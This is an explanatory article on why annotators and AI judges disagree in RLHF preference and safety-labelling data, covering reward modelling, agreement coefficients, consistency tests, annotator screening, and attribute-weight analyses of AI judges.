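# Diagnosing why annotators disagree in AI alignment training data

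## Three ways annotators can disagree

Developers train language models, such as those behind chatbots, in two broad stages. First, the model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Then developers adjust it using judgments about which of its responses are better, or which are safe. Much of the work of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want, happens in this second stage.

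Annotators, the people who give these judgments, often disagree about which of two responses is better. Sometimes one of them has misread the task, but quite often nobody has made a mistake. They considered different factors, saw different amounts of the same factor, or agreed on all of that but weighed the factors differently. A developer needs to know which of these happened to respond sensibly to the disagreement, and can't tell from the votes alone.

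### How verdicts become a reward

Annotators mostly do one of two jobs. In a paired comparison, they read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. In safety labelling, they read a single response and mark it safe or unsafe, usually under written guidelines. Both jobs produce a verdict, meaning an overall judgment such as "A is better" or "unsafe".

A language model in training produces far more responses than people could ever read, so developers train a second model to stand in for the annotators. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual link between rewards and verdicts, the Bradley–Terry formula:

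P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

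It is worth following a split vote through this formula. Suppose ten annotators judge one pair and seven choose A. If that pair were the only data, the best fit would be a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With one vote each way, the best fit is a difference of zero, which amounts to a tie. That is a fair description of two annotators who could hardly choose. It is a poor description of two who held firm and opposite views. (A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once and carries over what it learns from similar ones, so it will seldom land on an exact tie, but the two votes still pull against each other.)

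*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this pooling as standard practice: developers merge the comparisons from all annotators, fit a single reward model and optimise against its score. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators differ. The first two assumptions fail when an annotator makes a mistake or gives a non-attitude, an answer with no stable opinion behind it. The third can fail even when every annotator is careful and sincere.

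An annotator can also be an AI judge, a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade responses. Developers now get many of their verdicts this way. Lambert treats AI feedback as a default method, much cheaper than human labour, though the balance between human and AI verdicts remains unknown. AI judges also disagree with each other, and the same analysis applies to them.

### One model, three sources

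To say where a disagreement comes from, one needs some account of how a verdict comes about. A simple one starts from attributes, the qualities of a response that an annotator can judge separately from the verdict: usefulness, caution, accuracy, length. For each attribute the annotator perceives some difference between the two responses. Each attribute also has a weight, which is how far a given difference moves this particular annotator. The score for A over B is the sum of the products:

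score = (weight 1 × difference 1) + (weight 2 × difference 2) + …

A positive score means a vote for A and a negative score a vote for B.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use almost exactly this model to study AI judges, calling the first step perception and the second prioritization. They also pass the sum through the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley–Terry, which turns a score into a probability of choosing A, and add a constant for any general lean towards one side. They caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Applied to people, the model likewise assumes only that annotators' verdicts come out roughly as if they had multiplied and added in their heads.

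To diagnose disagreement, it helps to divide prioritization further, asking first which attributes have any weight at all and then how large the weights are. An attribute that counts towards an annotator's verdict is a consideration for that annotator. Two annotators can therefore differ in three ways: in their considerations, in the strengths they perceive, and in their weights.

Two annotators, Ann and Ben, compare two responses to a question about combining two medicines. Response A gives exact doses and timings. Response B is vaguer and tells the reader to ask a pharmacist first. A is more useful, and B is more cautious. The table lists the perceived differences as (usefulness, caution), A minus B, so (+2, −2) means the annotator sees A as two points more useful and two points less cautious. The weights are in the same order.

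| Where they differ | Ann sees | Ann's weights | Ann's score | Ben sees | Ben's weights | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations | (+2, −2) | 1, 0 | +2 | (+2, −2) | 0, 1 | −2 |
| Perceived strength | (+2, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | (+1, −2) | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights | (+2, −2) | 0.6, 0.4 | +0.4 | (+2, −2) | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.4 |

In every row, one annotator votes for A and the other for B, but the reasons differ. In the top row, Ann and Ben agree about what the responses are like, but Ann does not count caution, perhaps because she thinks the job is to reward helpful answers, and Ben does not count usefulness. In the middle row, both give the two attributes equal weight but read the responses differently. Ann thinks B is only slightly more careful than A, while Ben thinks A is only slightly more useful than B. If they agreed on how useful and careful each response is, they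 would vote the same way. In the bottom row, they agree about the responses and care about both attributes, but weight them differently.

The top and bottom rows of the table are less distinct than they look, because ignoring an attribute is the limiting case of giving it a small weight. They lead to different votes when the responses differ enough on that attribute. Suppose a new pair of responses has differences of (+2, −4), twice the earlier gap in caution. If Ann counts only usefulness, she still scores the pair +2 and votes for A. If her weights are 0.6 and 0.4, she now gets 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 and votes for B, as Ben does. With those weights, she votes for B whenever the gap in caution is more than one and a half times the gap in usefulness.

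An annotator who ignores caution and one who gives it a little weight can vote identically on one dataset and differently on another, depending on the items. If annotators record differences in whole points from −2 to +2, a difference in caution can be at most twice as large as a nonzero difference in usefulness. Anyone who puts more than two-thirds of the weight on usefulness will then vote just like someone who ignores caution, except on pairs where usefulness is tied.

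Weights and perceived strengths are also hard to tell apart, because only their product enters the score. Ann in the middle row sees (+2, −1) with equal weights of 0.5, so usefulness contributes +1 and caution −0.5. An annotator who saw (+2, −2), with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, would get the same two contributions. No number of verdicts on that pair could distinguish the two annotators, but judgments of each attribute could, which is why Cao and colleagues collect those separately from the overall choice.

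The firmness of a preference doesn't reveal the source of the disagreement, because the overall size of the weights is free to vary. A score of +0.4 corresponds to only about a 60% chance of choosing A, while a score of +2 corresponds to 88%. Replacing Ann's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with 3 and 2 raises her score on the original pair from +0.4 to +2 without changing the balance between the attributes.

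Safety labels fit the same scheme, except that the annotator judges only one response. The annotator adds up weighted strengths (such as how dangerous the information is and how clear the bad intent is) and marks the response unsafe if the total passes a threshold. Two annotators may use different thresholds, which is a form of the third source of disagreement, because halving the threshold has the same effect on the verdict as doubling every weight. A strict annotator is therefore one whose weights on signs of harm are all large.

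Some annotators apply a veto instead of weighing attributes against each other. For example, they reject any response that gives a dose without a warning, however useful it is. Rubrics for AI judges can also work this way, and Lambert gives an example with some items tagged "Hard Rule". A weighted sum can imitate a veto only if one attribute's weight is so large that nothing else can make up for it.

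The idea that people can share evidence and still disagree about how to combine it is much older than language models. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) traces it to psychological research on judgment, including Brehmer's 1976 work on social judgment theory. In that account, people with the same information may judge by different criteria, weight the same cues differently, or combine them by a different kind of rule, possibly one that allows vetoes. They may also hold different beliefs about how the evidence arose. The three-source model has no separate place for this last possibility, but in practice it would show up in perceived strength, for instance when one annotator takes a confident tone as a sign of knowledge and another takes it as bluffing.

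Recent annotation data shows a similar pattern. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted a separate set of weights to each of seven people who compared texts for psychological depth. They disagreed largely because they prioritized different qualities, for example narrative clarity over emotional immediacy, and most did so consistently. Two leaned mostly on engagement and authenticity, while another two had broadly high weights across many qualities. Seven people are too few to establish types of annotator, and the study treats its clusters as exploratory.

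### Why an agreement coefficient cannot tell them apart

The usual first step with a new set of verdicts is to compute how far the annotators agree. Raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label, flatters them, since two people who guessed would match some of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula for the most common one, Cohen's kappa:

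κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement between two annotators. Pₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is built from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing data, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

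A small example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, shows how much the correction can matter. Two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1, and they match on six. That is 60% raw agreement, which sounds respectable. But 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, and if one paired those labels at random, about 44% of the pairs would disagree. The observed figure of 40% is hardly lower. Alpha comes to 0.095, close to nothing. (Kappa for the same table is 0.091; it works out chance from each observer's own habits, where alpha pools the labels.)

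Ann and Ben now compare ten pairs of responses, A and B. In six pairs, one response is both more useful and more cautious, and both annotators choose it (A in three pairs, B in three). In the other four, one response is more useful and the other is more cautious. Ann chooses the more useful response each time, which is A twice and B twice, and Ben chooses the more cautious one. They agree on six of the ten pairs. Each chooses A five times and B five times, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and alpha is 0.24.

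These numbers could belong to any row of the table. Ann may consider only usefulness. She may instead give usefulness a weight of 0.6 and caution 0.4, with gaps of equal size in every pair. Or she and Ben may share equal weights, but wherever the two attributes conflict, Ann sees the gap in usefulness as twice the gap in caution, and Ben sees the reverse. All three cases produce the same twenty votes. Kappa and alpha are calculated only from the votes, so they are 0.2 and 0.24 in every case. More annotators or a different coefficient would not help tell the cases apart, because the input would still be a table of labels with no attributes in it.

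High agreement can be just as misleading. If Ann counts only usefulness and Ben only caution, they agreed on the six pairs for unrelated reasons. If the dataset had held only such pairs, kappa would have been 1, and the disagreement would have become apparent later, when the reward model had to score a response that was useful but reckless.

Xu and Jurgens (2026) make a related complaint in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. They observe that kappa and alpha don't distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators. Artstein, in a chapter on measuring agreement, shows that a single overall figure can hide hard items, complicated labels and differences between annotators, and argues for using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to pass or fail it.

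Disagreement also affects what a model learns. Many computational linguists have taken a coefficient of 0.8 as proof that data is fit for use, and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that this rule of thumb can mislead in both directions. A machine learner can tolerate data with low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. When the disagreement has a pattern, the learner learns the pattern as if it were part of the task, and its measured performance looks better than it is. Ann and Ben's disagreement has a pattern, whichever of the three sources caused it.

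Agreement coefficients are still useful for detecting disagreement, even though they can't show what caused it. For example, a sudden drop in kappa after a change of guidelines is well worth knowing about.

### From error to information

For a long time, the working assumption was that every item had one correct label and that disagreement was noise. Dawid and Skene's well-known 1979 statistical model makes this assumption explicit. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model gives each item a hidden true label and each annotator a set of error rates, and estimates both together from the labels. When Ann and Ben disagree, a method of this kind can only treat one or both of them as unreliable. Majority voting rests on the same assumption, and so does the practice of discarding items as too hard because annotators disagree on them.

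Over the past decade or so, many researchers in language processing have instead treated disagreement as information about how people differ. Some of them, known as perspectivists, build models that keep the diverse judgments rather than collapsing them into one "gold" label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a sensible middle position. Some disagreement is always noise, from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and how much of the rest is worth keeping depends on the task. They borrow a scale from earlier work on content analysis. At one end are tasks such as counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where a dissenting answer is just wrong. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but still leave some reasonable doubt, such as labelling an ambiguous image. At the far end are tasks such as identifying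 sexist language, where annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience.

Comparisons of chatbot responses involve questions at different points on this scale. A single verdict may depend both on whether a stated dose is correct, which is near the objective end because outside evidence can decide it, and on whether the answer was cautious enough, which is near the subjective end.

Kraus and Kroll also retell a story that warns against pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at UCLA set out to classify television programmes by how violent they were, and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In terms of the three-source model, one can always get agreement by forcing everyone to use the same considerations and weights, but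 those may not be the right ones.

In their survey, Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of annotator disagreement into three groups. Data factors come from the item itself, such as ambiguous wording, missing context, or facts that nobody in the task can check. Task factors come from how the job is set up, including vague guidelines, the screen layout, the fineness of the rating scale, and the order of the items. Annotator factors come from the person, and include moral values, personality, background, and inconsistency. They acknowledge that real cases do not always fit neatly into one group. The same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another, in which case the disagreement comes from both the data and the task.

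*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list of reasons why annotators disagree on safety labels. An annotator may have misunderstood the task or done it badly, the policy may be open to more than one reading, or annotators may hold different views of what is safe. This list helps more directly in deciding what to do, since the obvious responses are, respectively, to retrain the annotator, rewrite the policy or respect the difference.

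Both lists classify disagreements by cause. The three-source model classifies them by the step in the judgment at which they enter, and one cause can enter at different steps. Suppose a guideline is vague, which is a task factor. If it never mentions caution, Ann may leave caution out and Ben may bring it in, so they differ in their considerations. If it tells annotators to balance usefulness and caution without explaining how, they differ in their weights. If it requires "appropriate" caution without giving an example, they may see different amounts of it in the same sentence. "Policy ambiguity" would be a correct name for the cause in all three cases.

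Annotator factors can also lead to different kinds of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that community members label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The two groups most likely differ in how strong the language seems to them, since a phrase that sounds like a threat to an outsider may be a joke or a lyric to someone who grew up with it. Xu and Jurgens also cite a finding that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgments of toxicity, including their judgments of African American English. This correlation is harder to classify, because annotators may hear different amounts of hostility in the same words, or hear the same amount and mind it to different degrees. Records of who the annotators are and how they labeled the text are consistent with either explanation. Telling the two apart requires asking annotators how hostile the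 words seemed, separately from whether the text should pass.

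## Collecting usable judgments and screening out error

Asking separately about hostility and acceptability helps only if annotators know whose standard to apply. A developer can ask annotators for their own view or tell them to follow a rule, and a split vote means something different in each case.

### A view or a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators report what they believe and the dataset keeps the variety, which is what a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary would want. A company training a model to enforce its content policy would want prescriptive annotation, where annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

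Suppose a policy allows exact doses for common medicines, and Ben marks such a response unsafe because he thinks the policy is reckless. Under prescriptive annotation, his label is an error even if it is sincere. Disagreement in this case means either that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and both problems need fixing. Under descriptive annotation, Ben's label is what the developer asked for, but a careless label can look the same, and there is no correct answer to check it against.

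Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.20). The second group followed detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). The third group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using only a short definition, and agreed no more than the first group (72.5%, kappa 0.15). Annotators who receive a one-line definition of "helpful" are therefore probably giving their own views, even if the developer intended otherwise.

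Where a rule does apply, recording which clause each annotator used lets a developer see whether Ann and Ben applied different clauses or read the same clause differently. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that this link between guideline and item usually gets lost during annotation.

### What to record

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A persistent identifier for each annotator | Comparing annotators with themselves and finding habits that run through their verdicts |
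| Several annotators per item | Seeing disagreement at all |
| Many items per annotator | Learning how one person judges, which later estimates of personal weights depend on |
| Repeated items | Measuring how often annotators change their own verdicts |
| Reversed response order | Separating a preference for a response from a preference for a position |
| Attribute questions | Separating perceived strength from weight |
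| An "unclear" option, stored apart from blanks | Distinguishing an annotator who couldn't decide from one who skipped the item |
| A short reason | Catching misunderstandings and getting a first hint of the annotator's considerations |

The annotator identifier takes almost no effort to record, and most of the other records depend on it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used identifiers and overlapping items to split the variation in one set of labels into item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and consistent similarities or differences in how pairs of annotators read items. Much of the disagreement came from the stable tendencies of particular annotators rather than from difficult items, and pooled labels would have hidden those tendencies.

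Attribute questions should come after the verdict, because asking about caution first may lead annotators to weigh it when they would otherwise have ignored it. Cao and colleagues asked their human annotators for an overall preference before any attribute, though they acknowledge that the first answer may anchor the later ones. Leaving time between the two helps. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the overall similarity of two responses on one day and their similarity in meaning and form on the next, and they saw the second day's instructions only after the first day was over.

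An option to declare a tie or an unclear case needs watching too, because people use it very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie, while one did so on 25.7% of pairs. Two annotators with the same tastes could disagree just because one declares ties more readily.

The reasons annotators give for their choices may not be reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 annotators choose between AI responses and then justify each choice on a separate page. The page showed one response with no A or B label, so annotators had to rely on memory to recognize it. On a fifth of the trials, it was the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had picked. Annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Annotators can make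 up a reason on the spot if they write it after the verdict, so it is safer to collect reasons while both responses are still on the screen.

### Testing annotators against themselves

The most basic screening test is repeat reliability. The developer puts some items back into an annotator's queue, hides the earlier answers, and counts how often the verdict stays the same. The interval matters because annotators may remember their earlier answers if only a few minutes have passed. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported self-agreement, mostly with repeats in the same session. Two of those papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment.

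The next test repeats a pair with the two responses swapped. An annotator with a real preference picks the same response in its new position. Someone who always clicks on the left gets a perfect score on a plain repeat but fails whenever the responses are swapped. Milder position effects are common enough to check for. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) presented responses one after the other and found that people rated the later one more favourably.

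Rewording tests whether annotators respond to meaning or to phrasing. The developer changes the wording of the prompt or the question but keeps the content, then asks again. This is difficult because even a slight shift in meaning gives an annotator a good reason to change their answer.

Finally, the developer checks that annotators understood the task, using a few items with obvious answers. Broukhim and colleagues paired a coherent response with a nonsensical one, and 12 of 106 people preferred the nonsensical one. Such items catch inattention but can miss a careful annotator who has misunderstood the task, such as one who rates the wrong part of a conversation. The short reasons are more useful for finding these misunderstandings.

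*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* fits several of these tests into about an hour of work per person. In each round, eight annotators rated the similarity of 41 or 42 pairs on a five-point scale. Three pairs came back at least 12 items later with the order reversed, and two pairs had the same response on both sides. The annotators reproduced 16 of 24 overall ratings exactly and changed the other eight by one point. They gave the identical pairs the top rating 46 of 48 times. Yet their agreement on overall similarity was modest, with an alpha of 0.373, so much of the difference between them was probably stable. Every repeated pair was also reversed, so a changed rating could come from the repetition or the reversal. Leaving half the repeats in their original order would separate the two effects.

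### How often people change their verdicts

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label items for four language tasks, including spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the workers labeled the same items again two weeks later, they gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The most consistent worker repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so a few bad annotators can't explain the result. However, the researchers had picked items that earlier annotators disagreed on, and workers would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

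Preferences between chatbot responses look no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Ten of them came back after three days and favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Some of the other 24 may have turned into ties. They kept their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", against 58.6% for "slightly better". Recording the strength of a preference is therefore an easy way to get a hint about which judgments will last. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged rhetorical contrasts in research papers, using labels that included "annoying", and kept 61 and 67 of their 80 repeated labels.

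An annotator who changes a verdict may have learnt something rather than made a mistake. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared the labels annotators gave to social influence techniques before and after a long period of annotation. Annotators agreed more with their own earlier labels than with each other (alpha 0.442 against about 0.32), but the paper notes that perfect self-agreement would have meant that nobody had learnt anything. A developer who suspects learning can check whether later verdicts follow the guidelines more closely than earlier ones.

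Unstable labels may also go unnoticed after the reward model is trained. When Wu deliberately swapped the winner and loser in 10% of training pairs, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the pairs halved the gap between the models' scores for better and worse responses. Swaps did the most damage in close pairs, where people also waver most.

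### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort annotators' answers by what produced them. Their scheme draws on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Test | Treatment |
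|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the annotator answers because the task demands it | The verdict changes on a repeat, even where the content offers little to have a preference about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | The verdict changes with the wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
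| Measurement artifact | Confusion, skimming or a fault in the task | The annotator fails a check of understanding, or the verdict follows the order of the responses | Fix the task or screen the annotator |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | The verdict survives repeats and rewording and fits the annotator's related verdicts | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

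Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated a plain exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could fairly call balanced or evasive.

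These proportions describe only answers that had already failed a repeat test, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is also less clear than the table suggests. The repeat test detects both, and the researchers separated them by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows partly from that definition.

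In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a nearly equivalent request in different technical language.

All of these tests can miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be consistent and still disagree. In the three-source model, they differ in their considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing annotators or comparing how groups respond to related items.

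### How much disagreement does instability explain?

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge the same pairs twice, and each gives the same verdict both times on 80% of them. How often would they disagree with each other if they were only inconsistent and had no opposing views?

Assume that both have the same usual answer to each pair, and that each gives it with probability q, independently on every occasion. Assume also that q is the same for both people and all pairs. An annotator repeats a verdict by giving the usual answer twice or the unusual answer twice:

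q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, so q ≈ 0.887

Each of them departs from the usual answer about 11% of the time. They disagree with each other when exactly one of them departs from it:

2 × 0.887 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

Instability alone thus produces 20% disagreement, the same rate at which each of them disagrees with themselves. Now let their usual answers differ on a share s of the pairs. On those pairs they disagree 80% of the time, so the total is:

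disagreement = 0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8 × s = 0.2 + 0.6s

If they actually disagree on 35% of pairs, s is 0.25, which means they lean opposite ways on a quarter of the pairs and instability produces the rest of the disagreement.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each annotator is equally inconsistent on every pair. Suppose Ann flips a coin on 40% of the pairs and never wavers on the others, which also gives 80% repetition, and Ben does the same. If they waver on the same pairs, they disagree on 20% of the whole set. If they waver on entirely different pairs, one of them is guessing on 80% of the set, and they disagree on 40%. That is the most they can disagree without favoring opposite answers on any pair. At 80% repetition, the baseline therefore ranges from 20% to 40%, and an observed disagreement of 35% may involve no opposing views. Having each person judge the same pairs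 several times narrows the range, because it shows where they waver.

The independence assumption can also fail. The baseline will be too low if annotators remember their earlier answers, because they will look more consistent than they are, and too high if they learn between sessions.

In the offensive-language task of Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. By the same reasoning, instability alone could produce anywhere from about 26% to 50% disagreement, and the observed 31.7% is near the bottom of that range. We therefore can't assume that the annotators held different views about offensiveness on these deliberately contentious items.

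Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would help explain individual items. If annotators give the same label when an item is repeated but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement with each other was low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, and their labels did not match what the agreement patterns predicted. Repeated items can be used to measure how much disagreement is left to explain, but explaining it requires other evidence.

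### Reading behaviour and the number of annotators

Some of that evidence comes from how annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference items so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each item. Those who disagreed were more likely to loop back and forth between the two responses. They also took slightly longer paths through the text and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Those who agreed were more likely to reread something.

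Looping suggests indecision, and two people with firm, opposite views would have little reason to do it. Reading data might therefore help separate close calls from real conflict, but the differences are small and appear only on average, so they can't be used to classify any single verdict. The study also found that people often skip the ends of responses, especially the end of the response they reject. If Response B advises asking a pharmacist only in its last sentence, an annotator who stops early won't see that advice. They will then seem to perceive less caution in the same text than others do, when in fact they didn't finish reading it.

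Adding annotators makes an average more dependable. Broukhim and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. For written responses it was 0.24 with one annotator and 0.74 for the average of about nine; for spoken ones it rose from 0.31 to 0.81. These figures follow the standard formula for averaging k annotators, each with reliability r:

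reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.24, three annotators give about 0.49 and eighteen give about 0.85, so the gains shrink quickly.

Pooled preferences can be reliable even when annotators disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, and random halves of its data gave almost the same pooled preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. Reliability could be this high even if a minority consistently preferred the opposite, because each half would contain a similar share of that minority. To learn what individuals think, a developer needs more items and repeated judgments from each person.

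### Screening without removing dissenters

The usual screening methods often silence minorities, as some researchers worry. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ways of filtering out spammers, people who click through without doing the work. They used two datasets with known spammers, one of them a set of safety labels from 123 annotators. The filters often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the rest. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from the genuine annotators' average.

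A developer can exclude annotators for contradicting themselves, but not merely for disagreeing with the majority. An annotator who rejects what everyone else accepts, and does so again two weeks later with the order reversed, is giving information. But repeating items unchanged is not enough to identify unreliable annotators. Most of the spammers Fleisig and colleagues studied were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and the recognisable ones tended to give the same answer to everything, so they would pass a repeat test. In paired comparisons, reversing the order of the responses exposes these spammers. In safety labelling, a developer can include a few obviously safe items and a few obviously unsafe ones, so that anyone who gives them all the same label makes clear errors.

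Statistical models can also look for disagreement that a whole group shares. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that distinguishes such disagreement from spam in simulated data. The model has trouble when few members of the minority judged an item. It also overestimates disagreement when there is very little and underestimates it when there is a lot.

Excluding people for inconsistency can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators had rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. They may have been more careful, but the scale may also explain some of the difference, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and political variables explained almost none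 of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter was not removing one group. Even so, a developer should compare the majority verdicts before and after any exclusion, and collect more judgments on the items where they flip.

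## Testing whether annotators see the same qualities in a response

Suppose Ann and Ben have both passed the screening and still disagree. They may see different things in the responses. To find out, the developer asks annotators which response is more useful, which is more cautious, and which is more accurate, separately from asking for their verdict. The developer then computes agreement on these attributes once for annotators whose verdicts matched and once for annotators whose verdicts differed.

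If annotators vote differently because they perceive the responses differently, they should agree on attributes clearly less often when their verdicts differ than when their verdicts match. If they see the same qualities but weigh them differently, attribute agreement should be about the same in both cases. The gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone, because almost everyone agrees on some attributes, such as which response is longer.

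### Twenty-one AI judges

Cao and colleagues ran this test with AI judges. They had 21 language models give a verdict on each of 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. The models also answered which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, warmth, verbosity and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million requests. An answer counted only if the judge picked the same response both times. The main comparison leaves out two of the smallest models, which chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time.

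Among the other 19 judges, pairs who chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons. Pairs who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus". In one case, a user asked for the best home workout routine. One response listed exercises, while the other said the best routine depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer. The judges preferred the list 11 to 8, but all 19 found it more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer on insightfulness found the other response more insightful.

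In a stricter version of the test, Cao and colleagues selected only cases in which both judges had given consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they conflicted on at least one attribute. Some of these disagreements may come from attributes that one judge couldn't settle, from qualities missing from the list of 87, or from noise. When the researchers required 40 shared attributes instead of 20, the disagreement rate fell to 7.5%, though this also changed which pairs of responses were in the sample.

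### What the judges' weights add

If judges largely agree on attributes, the most likely source of their disagreement is how they weight them. Cao and colleagues fitted the weighted-sum model to each judge's verdicts, with one weight per attribute. Each judge's weights were stable across separate halves of the data, with reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986. Between different judges, the average correlation of the weights was only 0.609. Estimation error can't explain a figure that low, because 19 simulated judges with identical weights, fitted in the same way, had an average correlation of 0.944. Even two models from the same family differed. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

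These weights could still reflect differences in perception, since each judge's fit used its own attribute answers. The researchers therefore refitted every judge using the same majority answers. The weights remained just as different (0.575) and predicted the judges' verdicts almost as well (82.0% against 82.2%). However, a judge that reads accuracy differently from the majority will seem to give little weight to accuracy as the majority reads it, so a difference in perception can still appear as a difference in weight.

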